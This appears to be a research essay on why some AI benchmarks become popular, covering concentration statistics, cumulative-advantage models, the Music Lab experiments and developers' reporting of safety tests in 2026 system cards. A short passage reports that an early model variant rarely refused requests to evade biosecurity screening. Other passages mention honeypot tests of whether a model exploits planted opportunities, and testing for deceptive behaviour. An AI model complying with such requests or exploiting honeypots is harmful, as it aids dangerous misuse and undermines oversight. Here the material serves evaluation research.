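For recent language models, the most detailed count is the one that Baack and colleagues made from launch announcements in 2025. Of the 139 models, 112 had at least one highlighted benchmark. AIME 2025 appeared in 46.8% of releases, the tenth most frequently highlighted benchmark in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. (No whole number of releases out of 139 gives 16.0%. The percentages fit 44, 23 and 15 out of 94, which is probably the number of releases left after different sizes of the same model were merged.)

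Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each highlighted by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. Only 17 were highlighted by six or more of the 11 developers.

The published frequencies imply a total of roughly 900 to 1,400 highlights, assuming that they all count releases in the same way. AIME 2025 therefore received less than 5% of the highlights, even though it appeared in nearly half of the releases. The top 15 benchmarks together received between 27% and 47%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) was below 0.02, far from the value of 1 it would have if one benchmark received every highlight.

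The Gini coefficient calculated from the same frequencies is roughly 0.5 to 0.6. It would have been about 0.25 if developers had spread their highlights at random over the 231 benchmarks, so use was much more concentrated than chance would produce. This estimate excludes benchmarks that no developer highlighted, and including them would raise it.

AIME 2025 could appear in so many releases yet make up such a small share of benchmark mentions because a typical release highlighted ten to 15 benchmarks. The long tail suggests that many of the others a developer reports alongside AIME 2025 are benchmarks that nobody else reports. The shared benchmarks make some comparison possible, and developers can use the rest to show what a particular model does well.

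The most popular benchmarks also differ between groups of developers. GPQA Diamond ranked first among Western developers and eighth among Chinese ones. MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, ranked second among Western developers and thirtieth among Chinese ones. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, ranked first among models whose weights anyone can download and fourteenth among closed models. A new benchmark could therefore become standard in one group while remaining obscure in another.

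The overall share of benchmarks used by only one developer, 63.2%, depends on how many developers are in the sample. The share was 70.3% among Western developers alone and 64.7% among Chinese developers alone. Both are higher partly because a benchmark shared by one Western and one Chinese developer counts as shared only in the pooled data.

The tail also includes 36 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found were created at least partly by the developer that highlighted them. More than half of these came out in 2025. A developer's use of its own benchmark isn't uptake, so the tail contains fewer independent choices than it seems to, although others may also use some of the 36.

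### How the leaders can change so quickly

Of the benchmarks that developers highlighted in 2025, 71.9% had come out within the previous three years, including 28.1% that came out in 2025 itself. Rapid turnover could explain this, but so could growth in the number of new benchmarks, even if developers never abandoned old ones. If the number of new benchmarks grew by half every year and all of them stayed in use, about 70% of the benchmarks in use would be less than three years old.

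Results for individual benchmarks give better evidence that established benchmarks lose users and that new ones can reach a third or more of all models in about a year. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected the results in developers' technical reports for 117 models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. AIME 2025 had scores for 61 of the models. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions released in January 2025, had scores for 56, and BrowseComp, a web-search test from April 2025, had scores for 36. Two standard benchmarks from 2021 had scores for far fewer models. GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, had scores for ten, and the programming test HumanEval had scores for four.

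Zhu and colleagues also compared the age of each benchmark with the number of models that had scores on it. The rank correlation was 0.02, so older benchmarks had essentially no advantage, whereas under Simon's rule they should on average receive more of the current uses. But among benchmarks less than six months old, the correlation was 0.62. This suggests a new benchmark takes some months to appear in reports, after which its age matters little.

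Zhu and colleagues started with 416 benchmarks and kept 158, after dropping those with scores for fewer than three models and merging some versions. The data therefore exclude benchmarks that everyone had abandoned and new ones that nobody had taken up, so the correlation provides little evidence about a new benchmark's chance of getting its first three users, the stage at which Simon's model predicts the most difficulty.

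A few benchmarks can be widely used and most rarely used, even as the popular ones change quickly, because developers need some benchmarks in common but not the same ones forever. As a shared benchmark becomes saturated, developers gain less from reporting it and can move to a harder one. AIME 2025 was close to this point, with an average score of about 89%, weighted towards stronger models. The next leading benchmark may be just as widely shared, so a change of leader need not increase the use of less popular benchmarks.

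Some of the successors came from established benchmark families. AIME 2025 kept the familiar name and format of AIME 2024, and MMLU-Pro benefited from MMLU's reputation. A family of benchmarks can therefore stay in use even when its questions change. Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp are stronger evidence against lock-in because neither had an earlier edition.

New purposes also created opportunities for new benchmarks. Baack and colleagues classified 12 of the benchmarks as tests of strategic planning, in which a model has to plan and carry out the steps towards a goal. All 12 came out in 2025, compared with eight of the 51 mathematics benchmarks. This fits the first-mover advantage that Newman found in a new field of research.

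This is good evidence that individual capability benchmarks do not become permanently locked in. In 2025 and early 2026, developers repeatedly adopted new benchmarks even though older ones had been used far more. In Arthur's model, that cannot happen once a technology is locked in. But past popularity could still help determine which of several new benchmarks becomes the next leader.

### Concentration among the institutions behind benchmarks

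Cebrian and colleagues reported much higher concentration, but they measured which institutions stand behind influential benchmarks. They gave each benchmark an authority score based on its citations, c, and GitHub stars, s:

a = log(1 + c) + 0.25 log(1 + s).

They then divided each benchmark's score equally among its authors' institutions and added up each institution's total. The top three institutions had shares of 0.31, 0.094 and 0.083. The top ten of the 424 institutions had more than 60% of the total, and the Gini coefficient was about 0.89.

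These figures do not fit the others in the paper's first version. A share of 0.31 alone adds 0.31², or 0.096, to the HHI, and the top three shares together add 0.112. Yet the paper gives an HHI of 0.042 for institutions, which would limit the largest share to about 0.20. A table of robustness checks starts from an HHI of 0.020, which would lower that limit to 0.14.

The Gini coefficients are also confusing. The same table has a baseline of 0.675, with no indication of whether it refers to benchmarks or institutions. Two other coefficients are 0.889 for countries and 0.477 for the number of links in a network of benchmarks, authors and institutions. Each may be correct for what it measures, but none can serve as the single measure of how concentrated benchmark use is.

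The network results mostly reflect the length of author lists, because a benchmark's links go to its authors and their institutions, regardless of how much it is used. BIG-bench, with about 450 such links, was connected to 18.8% of the other members of the network. The next most connected benchmark was linked to 2.9%.

The authority score uses logarithms, so a benchmark with 10,000 citations gets only about twice as many points for its citations as a benchmark with 100. An institution that produced ten benchmarks with 100 citations each would far outscore one that produced a single benchmark with 10,000. A large share may therefore reflect how many benchmarks an institution makes rather than how heavily people use them.

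The data on institutions are partly guesses, because Cebrian and colleagues asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where each author worked in the year of publication. If the model tended to name famous institutions when unsure, the results would overstate concentration. Counting different spellings of an institution's name as separate institutions would understate concentration. The paper is inconsistent about whether the team merged these spellings.

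Citations also accumulate, so a benchmark can keep a high authority score after it becomes less popular. GSM8K was among the 20 benchmarks with the most authority in June 2025, but only ten of the 117 models that Zhu and colleagues examined had GSM8K scores.

A small number of institutions probably produced a large part of the well-known benchmarks in the registry. Koch and colleagues found the same for datasets, using different data. The degree of concentration is uncertain, and so is whether it is rising or falling. Cebrian and colleagues estimated that it was falling by about 14% a year, but the confidence interval included zero.

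Even if a few institutions produced most of the popular benchmarks, it would not follow that a few tests get most of the uses. One laboratory could produce half of all popular benchmarks and replace each of them every year. That would still be a problem for an unknown team with a new test, but the team would not be competing with an entrenched test.

### What is missing for safety tests

These counts are weak evidence about safety tests. Launch announcements leave out most safety results. Zhu and colleagues' rule would remove any safety test with scores for only one or two models. Most of the papers counted by Ott and colleagues and by Viswanathan and colleagues predate jailbreak tests.

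Safety tests may not be replaced as quickly as capability benchmarks, which turn over fast partly because models saturate the old ones. If new attacks keep succeeding on a safety test, its scores will continue to differ between models, and researchers will have less reason to replace it. Benchmark use may also change more slowly in papers than in announcements. A typical dataset in the papers that Viswanathan and colleagues examined was more than five years old, whereas most benchmarks in the 2025 announcements were less than three. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two figures come from different periods and only the first gives more weight to heavily used datasets.

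A direct count would be fairly simple for a single purpose, such as resistance to jailbreaks. A researcher could collect a year's papers that propose a new attack or defence and record every test on which each paper reports results, except tests created by the paper's own authors. This would give the share of papers that use the most popular test and the share of all uses that go to tests less than a year old. Repeating the count for the following year would show whether the same test was still the most popular. The researcher could do the same for system cards, preferably counting each developer once, since a few developers release most of the models.

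## Telling popularity apart from quality

Even if such a count showed that one jailbreak test accounted for most uses, its past popularity might not be the reason, because a few ordinary advantages can combine to produce a very skewed distribution.

Suppose that high quality, an early release, a famous author and code that runs each triple the number of people who use a test. There are 16 tests, one for each combination of these advantages, and people choose among them without knowing what others have used. The test with all four advantages gets 81 times as many uses as the test with none, and 32% of the total. That test and the four that lack only one advantage together get 74%.

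The growth of popular tests doesn't necessarily show whether quality or existing popularity is driving it. *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* compared the rich-get-richer rule with a model in which only fitness and age matter. The two predict the same average growth across many similar members of a network. To tell them apart, researchers have to find out what happens to a particular test when it gains uses for reasons unrelated to its merits.

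### Following each test over time

One approach is a regression of new uses on past uses, with a fixed effect for each benchmark:

log E(nᵢₜ) = α log kᵢₜ + qᵢ + mₜ.

Here E(nᵢₜ) is the expected number of new uses of test i in month t, and kᵢₜ is the number of uses it already had. The fixed effect qᵢ is a separate constant for each test. It absorbs everything about the test that stays the same, such as its questions and its authors' fame at launch. The term mₜ absorbs changes that affect all tests in a given month, such as a conference deadline. The remaining parameter, α, is the same exponent as in the models above. It is 0 if past use makes no difference and 1 under the proportional rule.

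The regression in effect compares each test with itself over time to estimate whether it gains users faster once it has more of them. But other things change too. If a test's authors repair its code in March and users arrive in April and May, the May arrivals will look like a result of the April ones. News of a good test may also take a year to spread, which produces accelerating growth even if nobody cares about comparability. Both problems make the estimate of α too large.

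Short records bias the estimate in the opposite direction. A lucky first month raises a test's past use in every later month, so its ordinary performance after that looks poor for such a popular test. Two years of monthly data on a few dozen tests might therefore produce an estimate that is too high or too low.

Ronda-Pupo and Pham (2017), in *The Evolutions of the Rich get Richer and the Fit get Richer*, estimated the effects of past popularity and fitness together for authors in the *Strategic Management Journal*. The exponent for citations averaged 0.29, so an author with ten times as many citations as another of equal fitness was only about twice as likely to receive the next one. Krapivsky and colleagues found an exponent of 0.86 for scientific papers without allowing for differences in fitness. With that exponent, a paper with ten times as many citations would be about seven times as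 likely to receive the next one. The first study covers authors in one journal and the second covers papers across science, but the gap is a reason to distrust estimates that leave fitness out.

Ronda-Pupo and Pham interpret fitness as scientific quality, but a constant for each author would also include the effects of a lasting reputation or a post at a famous university. A fixed effect for each benchmark has the same limitation. It can help isolate the effect of past use, but it doesn't show how much of the rest is due to quality.

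### Comparing near-identical tests

If two tests are equally good and come out together, quality and age cannot explain why one becomes more popular. *The impact factor's Matthew effect* (2009) applied this idea to papers that had each appeared in two journals. The copy in the journal with the higher impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles, received about twice as many citations on average. So where a paper is published strongly affects how often it is cited, although a journal's prestige is different from the paper's own past citations.

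Benchmarks rarely have exact duplicates, but AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 come fairly close, since both consist of problems from American school mathematics contests in the same year. In the data of Baack and colleagues, nearly three times as many releases highlighted AIME 2025 as HMMT 2025. Cumulative advantage would predict this, since developers already used AIME 2024. But the HMMT problems are generally harder, and developers may simply have preferred the AIME problems.

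Developers of a safety test could create a much better pair for comparison by randomly dividing one pool of harmful requests into two tests and releasing them under different names. If one test then became far more popular, its questions would be unlikely to explain why. The drawback is that this would split a new test's users when it most needs them.

### Using outside shocks and randomised publicity

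Sometimes an outside event makes existing work more visible without changing it. In *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang studied scientists who became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious appointment in American biomedical research. They compared citations to articles these scientists had published before the appointment with citations to a closely matched sample. The appointment increased citations, but the effect was small and short-lived.

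Fame had a larger effect when an article's quality was uncertain. According to MIT News, papers in new areas of research and in lower-profile journals gained the most. Safety testing of language models is a new area in which quality is hard to judge, so fame may matter more there than it did for the average article in the study.

For benchmarks, the ideal shock would give a test extra uses rather than famous authors. Suppose a public evaluation suite planned to add 20 tests in alphabetical order but ran out of money after ten. The first ten would gain scores for a reason unrelated to their quality, and researchers could compare their later use with that of the other ten. A developer's decision to feature a test in an announcement is less informative, because the developer may have chosen the test for its quality.

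Randomisation removes this problem. Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, repeatedly picked five new articles from the same journal at random and tweeted about one of them. The tweets came from 11 scientists who averaged about 15,000 followers. In the five journals with download data, the 50 tweeted articles had 3.9 times as many downloads as their controls on the day of the tweet, and 2.6 times as many the next day. Three years later, all 110 tweeted articles had 7% or 12% more citations than the 440 controls, depending on the database, and neither difference was statistically significant.

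A smaller trial, *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*, randomised 177 articles and also found no significant difference in citations. After two years, the promoted articles averaged 5.35 citations and the others 7.09. The promotion did not significantly increase website visits or downloads, so it may have failed to reach extra readers. In the larger trial, the tweets increased downloads but did not produce a comparable rise in citations, although a modest benefit is still possible. Neither trial gave any paper extra initial citations, so they provide little evidence on whether citations attract further citations. Experiments that assign early success test this more directly.

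### The Music Lab experiment

Each benchmark has only one history, so nobody can check whether HarmBench would become popular a second time. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) solved this problem for songs by running several histories side by side. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, mostly American teenagers and young adults. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it and then download it.

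In each of two experiments, the site assigned visitors at random to one of nine groups. The independent group, with about 1,400 people, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other eight groups, called worlds, had about 700 people each and also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All songs started with no downloads. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group.

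The second experiment made popularity more prominent by sorting the songs. The table uses the figures from Salganik and Watts (2009), *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of songs in the eight worlds | Random, in a grid | Most downloaded first, in one column |
| Chance that a visitor played the most popular song | About 20% | Almost 50% |
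| Chance that a visitor played a song of middling popularity | About 7% | About 5% |
| Gini coefficient in the independent group | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient in the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Success was more unequal in every world where people could see others' choices. In the first experiment, however, the typical Gini coefficient in those worlds was about 0.34, compared with 0.24 when people could not see others' choices. Social influence accounted for most of the inequality only in the second experiment.

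The worlds also produced different hits, despite having the same songs and the same kind of visitors. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but songs of any given quality could end up with very different shares. In the second experiment, knowing each song's quality reduced the error in predicting its share by only 16%, compared with guessing that all 48 songs would get equal shares.

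Some of this was due to the order of songs on the screen rather than the download counts, because the second experiment changed both. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) describes later work that separated the two effects, including a study by Hogg and Lerman in which position had twice the effect of social influence. Songs can also be ranked by quality instead of popularity. In the model of *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015), this makes the outcome entirely predictable, and social influence then helps the best songs become blockbusters. For safety tests, the equivalent of screen order may be the order in which a software package or a survey lists them.

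### What carries over to benchmark users

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the Music Lab data and divided each choice into two steps. Popularity affected which songs people played, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. If benchmark users behave the same way, popularity mainly affects which tests they look at, and they then use their own judgement to decide which of those to adopt.

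Experts can also look at more of the options. When Shulman and colleagues repeated the experiment with only ten songs, they found no evidence of social influence, probably because visitors could try every song. In a third Music Lab experiment, 2,930 mostly older visitors listened to about twice as many songs as visitors to the second had, and the worlds differed less. Salganik and Watts suspect that the extra listening kept good songs from being overlooked. A jailbreak specialist in late 2024 could have read the papers on all 12 jailbreak benchmarks that Chu and colleagues identified. Someone who needed a single safety result for a paper on another subject would probably have copied an earlier paper's choice of benchmark.

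The comparison with songs is less reassuring because a test, unlike a song, becomes more useful as other people publish scores on it. A researcher might run two tests, prefer the newer one and still report the older one because it allows a comparison with previous defences. Popularity would then affect which tests researchers report as well as which they try, so Music Lab may understate popularity's influence on benchmarks.

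The experiment also provides little evidence about latecomers. All 48 songs started together with no downloads, whereas a new safety test may have to compete with one that has hundreds of uses. And the "best" songs were the ones people liked most when they chose alone. A safety test could be the best in this sense because it is easy to install or makes most models look good. So a test that measures harm accurately but is tedious to run could still fail, even though the best songs rarely did.

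A ballad called "Life's Mystery" was in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds in the second experiment, but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds of the third. Overall, a song's success with visitors in one experiment was almost useless for predicting its success with visitors in the other. Academics and developers probably differ at least as much in what they want from a safety test as these visitors did in musical taste, so a test's popularity in papers may be a poor guide to whether developers will report it in system cards.

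### Which safety benchmarks attract citations

The most direct evidence on safety tests comes from Chu and colleagues, who looked for features shared by the more cited of their 31 benchmarks. Their main measure was citations per day since release, excluding self-citations.

A benchmark's popularity was most strongly related to its authors' fame, measured by h-index. A researcher with an h-index of 30 has 30 papers with at least 30 citations each. Chu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.71 between a benchmark's citations per day and the highest h-index among its authors. Reverse causation is unlikely to explain this, because one successful benchmark can raise an author's h-index by at most one point.

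Famous researchers may attract attention whatever they produce, or they may produce better benchmarks. They may also have more collaborators, who are likely to use the test early. Chu and colleagues say they cannot separate fame from quality and know of no accepted measure of quality that works at scale. An author's fame is also different from a test's past use. Even if fame caused all of the extra citations, this would show a Matthew effect among researchers, not that popular tests stay popular because people already use them.

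Benchmarks with code that Chu and colleagues managed to run also had significantly more citations per day than those with no accessible code (p = 0.004). The same was true of benchmarks whose code ran without changes (p = 0.005), but not of those whose code needed repairs. However, the published percentages imply that about 21 benchmarks had code that ran, seven had no accessible code and only three had code that could not be made to run. With so few in the last group, the study cannot show whether users reward code that works or just code that is public.

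Citations were not significantly correlated with coding standards, such as the score from Pylint, a program that checks code for errors and poor style. But only 27 benchmarks had a public repository, and a test on a sample that small would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about two times in three. More importantly, a carelessly written program can contain excellent test questions, and Pylint does not measure the qualities that matter most here, such as whether the requests are realistic and whether the scoring recognises harmful answers.

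The small sample makes even the strongest result, a correlation of 0.71, imprecise. Treating the 31 benchmarks as a sample from a larger population gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.47 to 0.85. Chu and colleagues instead treat them as a complete census of the benchmarks that met their criteria, but the uncertainty remains for readers who want to apply the result to later tests.

The data end on 1 November 2024. Of the 30 benchmarks with a known release date, 19 came out that year, so most had been available for ten months or less. Fame may matter most in this early period, before anyone has much experience with a test. The results also rely on citations as a proxy for use, and famous authors could plausibly attract many from papers that never run their benchmark.

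### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Another way to separate popularity from quality is to check whether a benchmark stays popular after people learn of its faults. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found that about 29% had answers that conflicted directly with peer-reviewed research. Yet more than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in the 2025 release announcements came after the review. Baack and colleagues conclude that criticism of a benchmark's quality does not seem to affect its popularity much.

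The timing of mentions alone does not show whether the July review's criticism affected the use of Humanity's Last Exam. The benchmark came out in January 2025, so if developers had mentioned it at a constant rate, about half of that year's mentions would have come after the review anyway. New benchmarks also usually take some months to catch on, which would raise that share. The review did not stop developers from using the benchmark, but it could have slowed its growth. Checking this would require the share of releases that mentioned the benchmark before and after July, and the same figures for a similar benchmark that received no such criticism.

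Developers also had a defensible reason to continue. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18% of the questions. If 29% of these have wrong answers, the errors affect about 5% of the benchmark. A model that answered everything correctly would lose about five points, and weaker models would lose fewer. A loss of this size hardly matters when comparing a score of 20% with one of 40%, but it would matter a lot when comparing two models near the top.

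Developers might therefore have known about the errors and valued comparability more, or they might never have looked. Their response to a corrected version is more revealing. SWE-bench Verified, a version of a programming benchmark with faulty tasks removed by human reviewers, was the seventh most popular benchmark in the 2025 announcements, while the original was not in the top 15. This suggests that developers care about quality when they can all move to a better version together, although it surely helped that OpenAI had released the corrected one.

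Being able to compare models is a weaker excuse for errors in a safety test. Suppose an automatic judge wrongly counts some harmless answers as harmful, at the same rate for every model. Researchers could still rank the models, but the scores would overstate how often each one gives harmful answers, which would mislead anyone deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Continued use of a faulty safety test would therefore be more worrying than continued use of Humanity's Last Exam, which measures knowledge and reasoning.

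### How much is established for safety tests

Nobody appears to have measured whether past use of a safety test causes further use. Chu and colleagues come closest, but they compared benchmarks at one point in time and did not examine how earlier use affects later use. The experiments that show cause and effect involved songs and scientific papers.

Some cumulative advantage among safety tests is still likely. Researchers have a reason to follow earlier choices because they want comparable results, and Music Lab shows that other people's choices can matter even without such a reason. It is much less certain that cumulative advantage explains most of the leading tests' popularity. If α is about 0.3, as Ronda-Pupo and Pham found for authors, a test with 100 times as many uses as an equally good newcomer is only about four times as likely to be used next. If α is 1, it is 100 times as likely.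 A new test with better questions or easier installation could overcome a fourfold disadvantage, but probably not a hundredfold one.

The 31 benchmarks would be a reasonable place to start measuring α. Most are now more than two years old, which is long enough to record how many papers reported results on each one every month and when its authors repaired or updated the code. The sample would also need newer tests, since people choosing a safety test today have many more options.

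## Finding out which safety tests developers report, and why

The developers of leading AI models report many of the same capability benchmarks but almost none of the same safety tests. Two tables in Stanford HAI's annual survey of AI, the *AI Index Report 2026*, use ticks to show which benchmark results developers reported for the same seven models, each from a different developer. One table has nine capability benchmarks, such as GPQA and AIME 2025. The other has nine "responsible AI" benchmarks, including HarmBench, the bias test BBQ, the jailbreak test StrongREJECT and WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge.

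| Model | Capability benchmarks reported, out of 9 | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large (Mistral) | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 36 of 63 cells (57%) | 5 of 63 cells (8%) |

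On average, four of the seven models have a result for each capability benchmark. The nine responsible-AI benchmarks have only five results in total. One is GPT-5.2's StrongREJECT result, and the other four are for Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral 3 Large. At most one of the nine has results for two models that can be compared, and none has results for more.

The gap depends partly on which tests Stanford HAI chose. The responsible-AI tests date from 2021 to 2024, while the capability list includes AIME 2025 and Humanity's Last Exam, both from 2025. Developers may have dropped some of the older safety tests for the same reasons they dropped GSM8K. OpenAI reported no GPT-5.2 result on MakeMePay, one of the older safety tests, even though it comes from OpenAI's own public collection.

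Developers also run many tests that are not on the list. GPT-5.2 has only one tick, but OpenAI's system card for the model covers a "cyber range" (a simulated network to attack), outside evaluations of its hacking ability, and four tests of whether it could speed up AI research. OpenAI had already published two of those four, MLE-Bench and PaperBench, for anyone to use. Stanford HAI acknowledges that developers do internal evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), but complains that they rarely disclose the results on a common set of benchmarks. The tables show how much safety testing developers have in common, which may be very different from how much they do in total.

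The tables also show that the safety tests reported in system cards are largely the developers' own. Established public tests such as HarmBench and BBQ are mostly missing, as newer ones are, so the popularity of older tests doesn't seem to be what keeps newer ones out.

### Outside tests in recent system cards

The models in those tables date from 2025. In early September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published newer system cards within two days of each other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147, which all involve finding or exploiting software flaws. It does not make clear who built each test. OSS-Fuzz is Google's bug-finding service for open-source software and Firefox 147 is a version of a web browser, so in these two cases outsiders may have supplied the software under attack and not the test.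 The card also covers testing by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

Most of the tests listed in the contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appear to be in-house. The exceptions are ExploitGym and separate evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models.

Anthropic and OpenAI both issued further system cards in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's review of Anthropic's card, covers a METR report, testing by UK AISI and a biology exercise with expert teams. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its dangerous-capability tests into biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, separately published results from its own tests of GPT-6.2.

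| Developer | Documents | Tests that may come from outside | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | System cards of September and November 2026 | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 | METR, UK AISI |
| OpenAI | System cards of September and November 2026 | ExploitGym | UK AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio |
| Google | Stanford HAI's entries for Gemini 3 | None of the nine on the list | Not covered |

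The row for Google is the weakest. It describes an older model and only says which of nine particular tests are missing.

Even system cards can be unclear about who built a test. Two days after releasing its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) added a note on the contribution of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, to a virology test called VCT. Anyone who counted outside tests before the note was added could have missed VCT.

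ExploitGym is the only test that the table lists for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Unless they built it together, at least one of them adopted it from someone else. It is not on Stanford HAI's list, so a safety test can spread between large developers without being one of the usual tests. However, OpenAI uses ExploitGym partly to check whether the model declines to exploit a "honeypot", a planted opportunity to misbehave, while it works on difficult problems. That result would not be comparable with the share of problems that another model solves. Counting the tests that developers share can therefore exaggerate how many scores can be compared.

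Outside testers often bring their own tests, which can be important without becoming popular. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says the organisation got access to the model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. One of its benchmarks consists of requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused these requests, though variants with full production safeguards consistently did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The test led to a change in the model before its release, whether or not other developers report scores on it.

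The biology exercise in Anthropic's November card would be even harder for another developer to repeat. According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, it had two scenarios with 16 participants each. In one scenario, 13 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without Claude Mythos 5.2, and 14 said so in the other. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed Anthropic's next biology threshold, but wanted to know how high a number would cross it.

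Developers seem more willing to compare their models with rivals' on capabilities than on safety. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra compares the model's safety results with those of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. For capabilities, the company compared Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Patience, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

### How much detail developers give

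A developer can name a test without explaining how it ran it or what the score means. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) measured how much detail was given in 186 reports that developers released with their models and in 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. They looked at seven areas: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report scored 0 for an area it left out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context.

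Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The developers' average may make their reporting look better than it was. The study's quarterly averages imply a mean of only 0.56 for the 186 reports at release, so the 0.77 probably includes results that developers published later.

But the comparison is also somewhat unfair to developers. Reuel and colleagues found third-party papers by searching for evaluations in each area, and a paper about bias is unlikely to score 0 for bias. They scored each developer's report in all seven areas, including those it did not mention. Part of the gap therefore comes from comparing specialised studies with general reports. It would be fairer to compare only the areas in which a developer reported something.

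Google had the highest average of the 16 organisations in the study's main table, at 1.30. OpenAI averaged 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. This order is almost the reverse of that in the responsible-AI table, where Anthropic had three ticks and Google none. The two studies measure different things. For example, Google scored 1.13 for environmental costs, while Anthropic scored 0. Reuel and colleagues also left out joint evaluations with organisations such as METR and UK AISI, because those evaluations concern subjects such as biosecurity. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well developers report tests of dangerous capabilities.

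A larger collection of scores also suggests that most public safety results come from outsiders. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The developer was the only one to report a score in 15.1% of cases for agentic benchmarks, which test whether a model can carry out tasks, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks. But the team drew heavily on leaderboards and evaluation software output, so it may have missed many of the safety results in system cards.

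Outsiders' scores can make a test more useful for comparison even if developers don't report their own, but only if different testers get similar results. Across all types of benchmark in the collection, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

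### What people at the companies say

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit model developers in September 2025. One said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Others described sensitive content as a high priority, because customers worry that offensive chatbot output would damage their reputation. Bias got less attention, and one interviewee at a company called it something "we downplay" in the current political climate.

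Some gaps in reporting have a technical explanation. Interviewees said that good methods were lacking for most kinds of social impact, and new ones take a long time to design. That cannot explain why reports on environmental impact became rarer after the third quarter of 2023, since developers had already shown they could write them. One interviewee said companies report nothing because they do not want to look bad.

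These interviewees attributed the lack of reporting to weak demand, missing methods and fear of embarrassment. None cited the popularity of another test. This is weak evidence that popularity has no effect, because there were only ten interviews and people may not think to mention that they run the tests everyone else runs.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry at the time. The industry participants did not use published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations. They relied on red-teaming, records of real conversations and user feedback, which they could keep adapting as their products changed. Published tests with fixed questions did little to help them decide what to do about a particular product.

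One participant also saw no clear consequence of scoring well or badly on a safety benchmark, except that a good score lets a company say its product is fine. If no decision depends on the score, a developer gains little from using a better test.

The builders often did not know whether anyone was using their benchmarks. One had put his on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether other developers had adopted it. He had planned to keep improving it but lost the incentive. Only one of the five builders regularly updated his benchmark.

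This suggests that an unused test can fall further behind because benchmarks need maintenance. If its authors don't hear of anyone using it and stop repairing the code or replacing questions that have leaked into training data, the next potential user finds a worse test than the last one did. Price's model of citations does not include this effect, because he assumed that a lack of success does a paper no harm. To prevent the decline, somebody has to tell authors about private uses of their tests, which published scores do not reveal.

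Li and colleagues recruited their participants through professional networks and social media, and the benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity. Teams that test for cyberattacks or biological weapons may choose differently. The September system cards suggest these teams do sometimes use outside tests.

### When reporting a test is worthwhile

A simple model can show how these incentives interact with popularity. Suppose a developer reports a test if

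v + c × n ≥ f.

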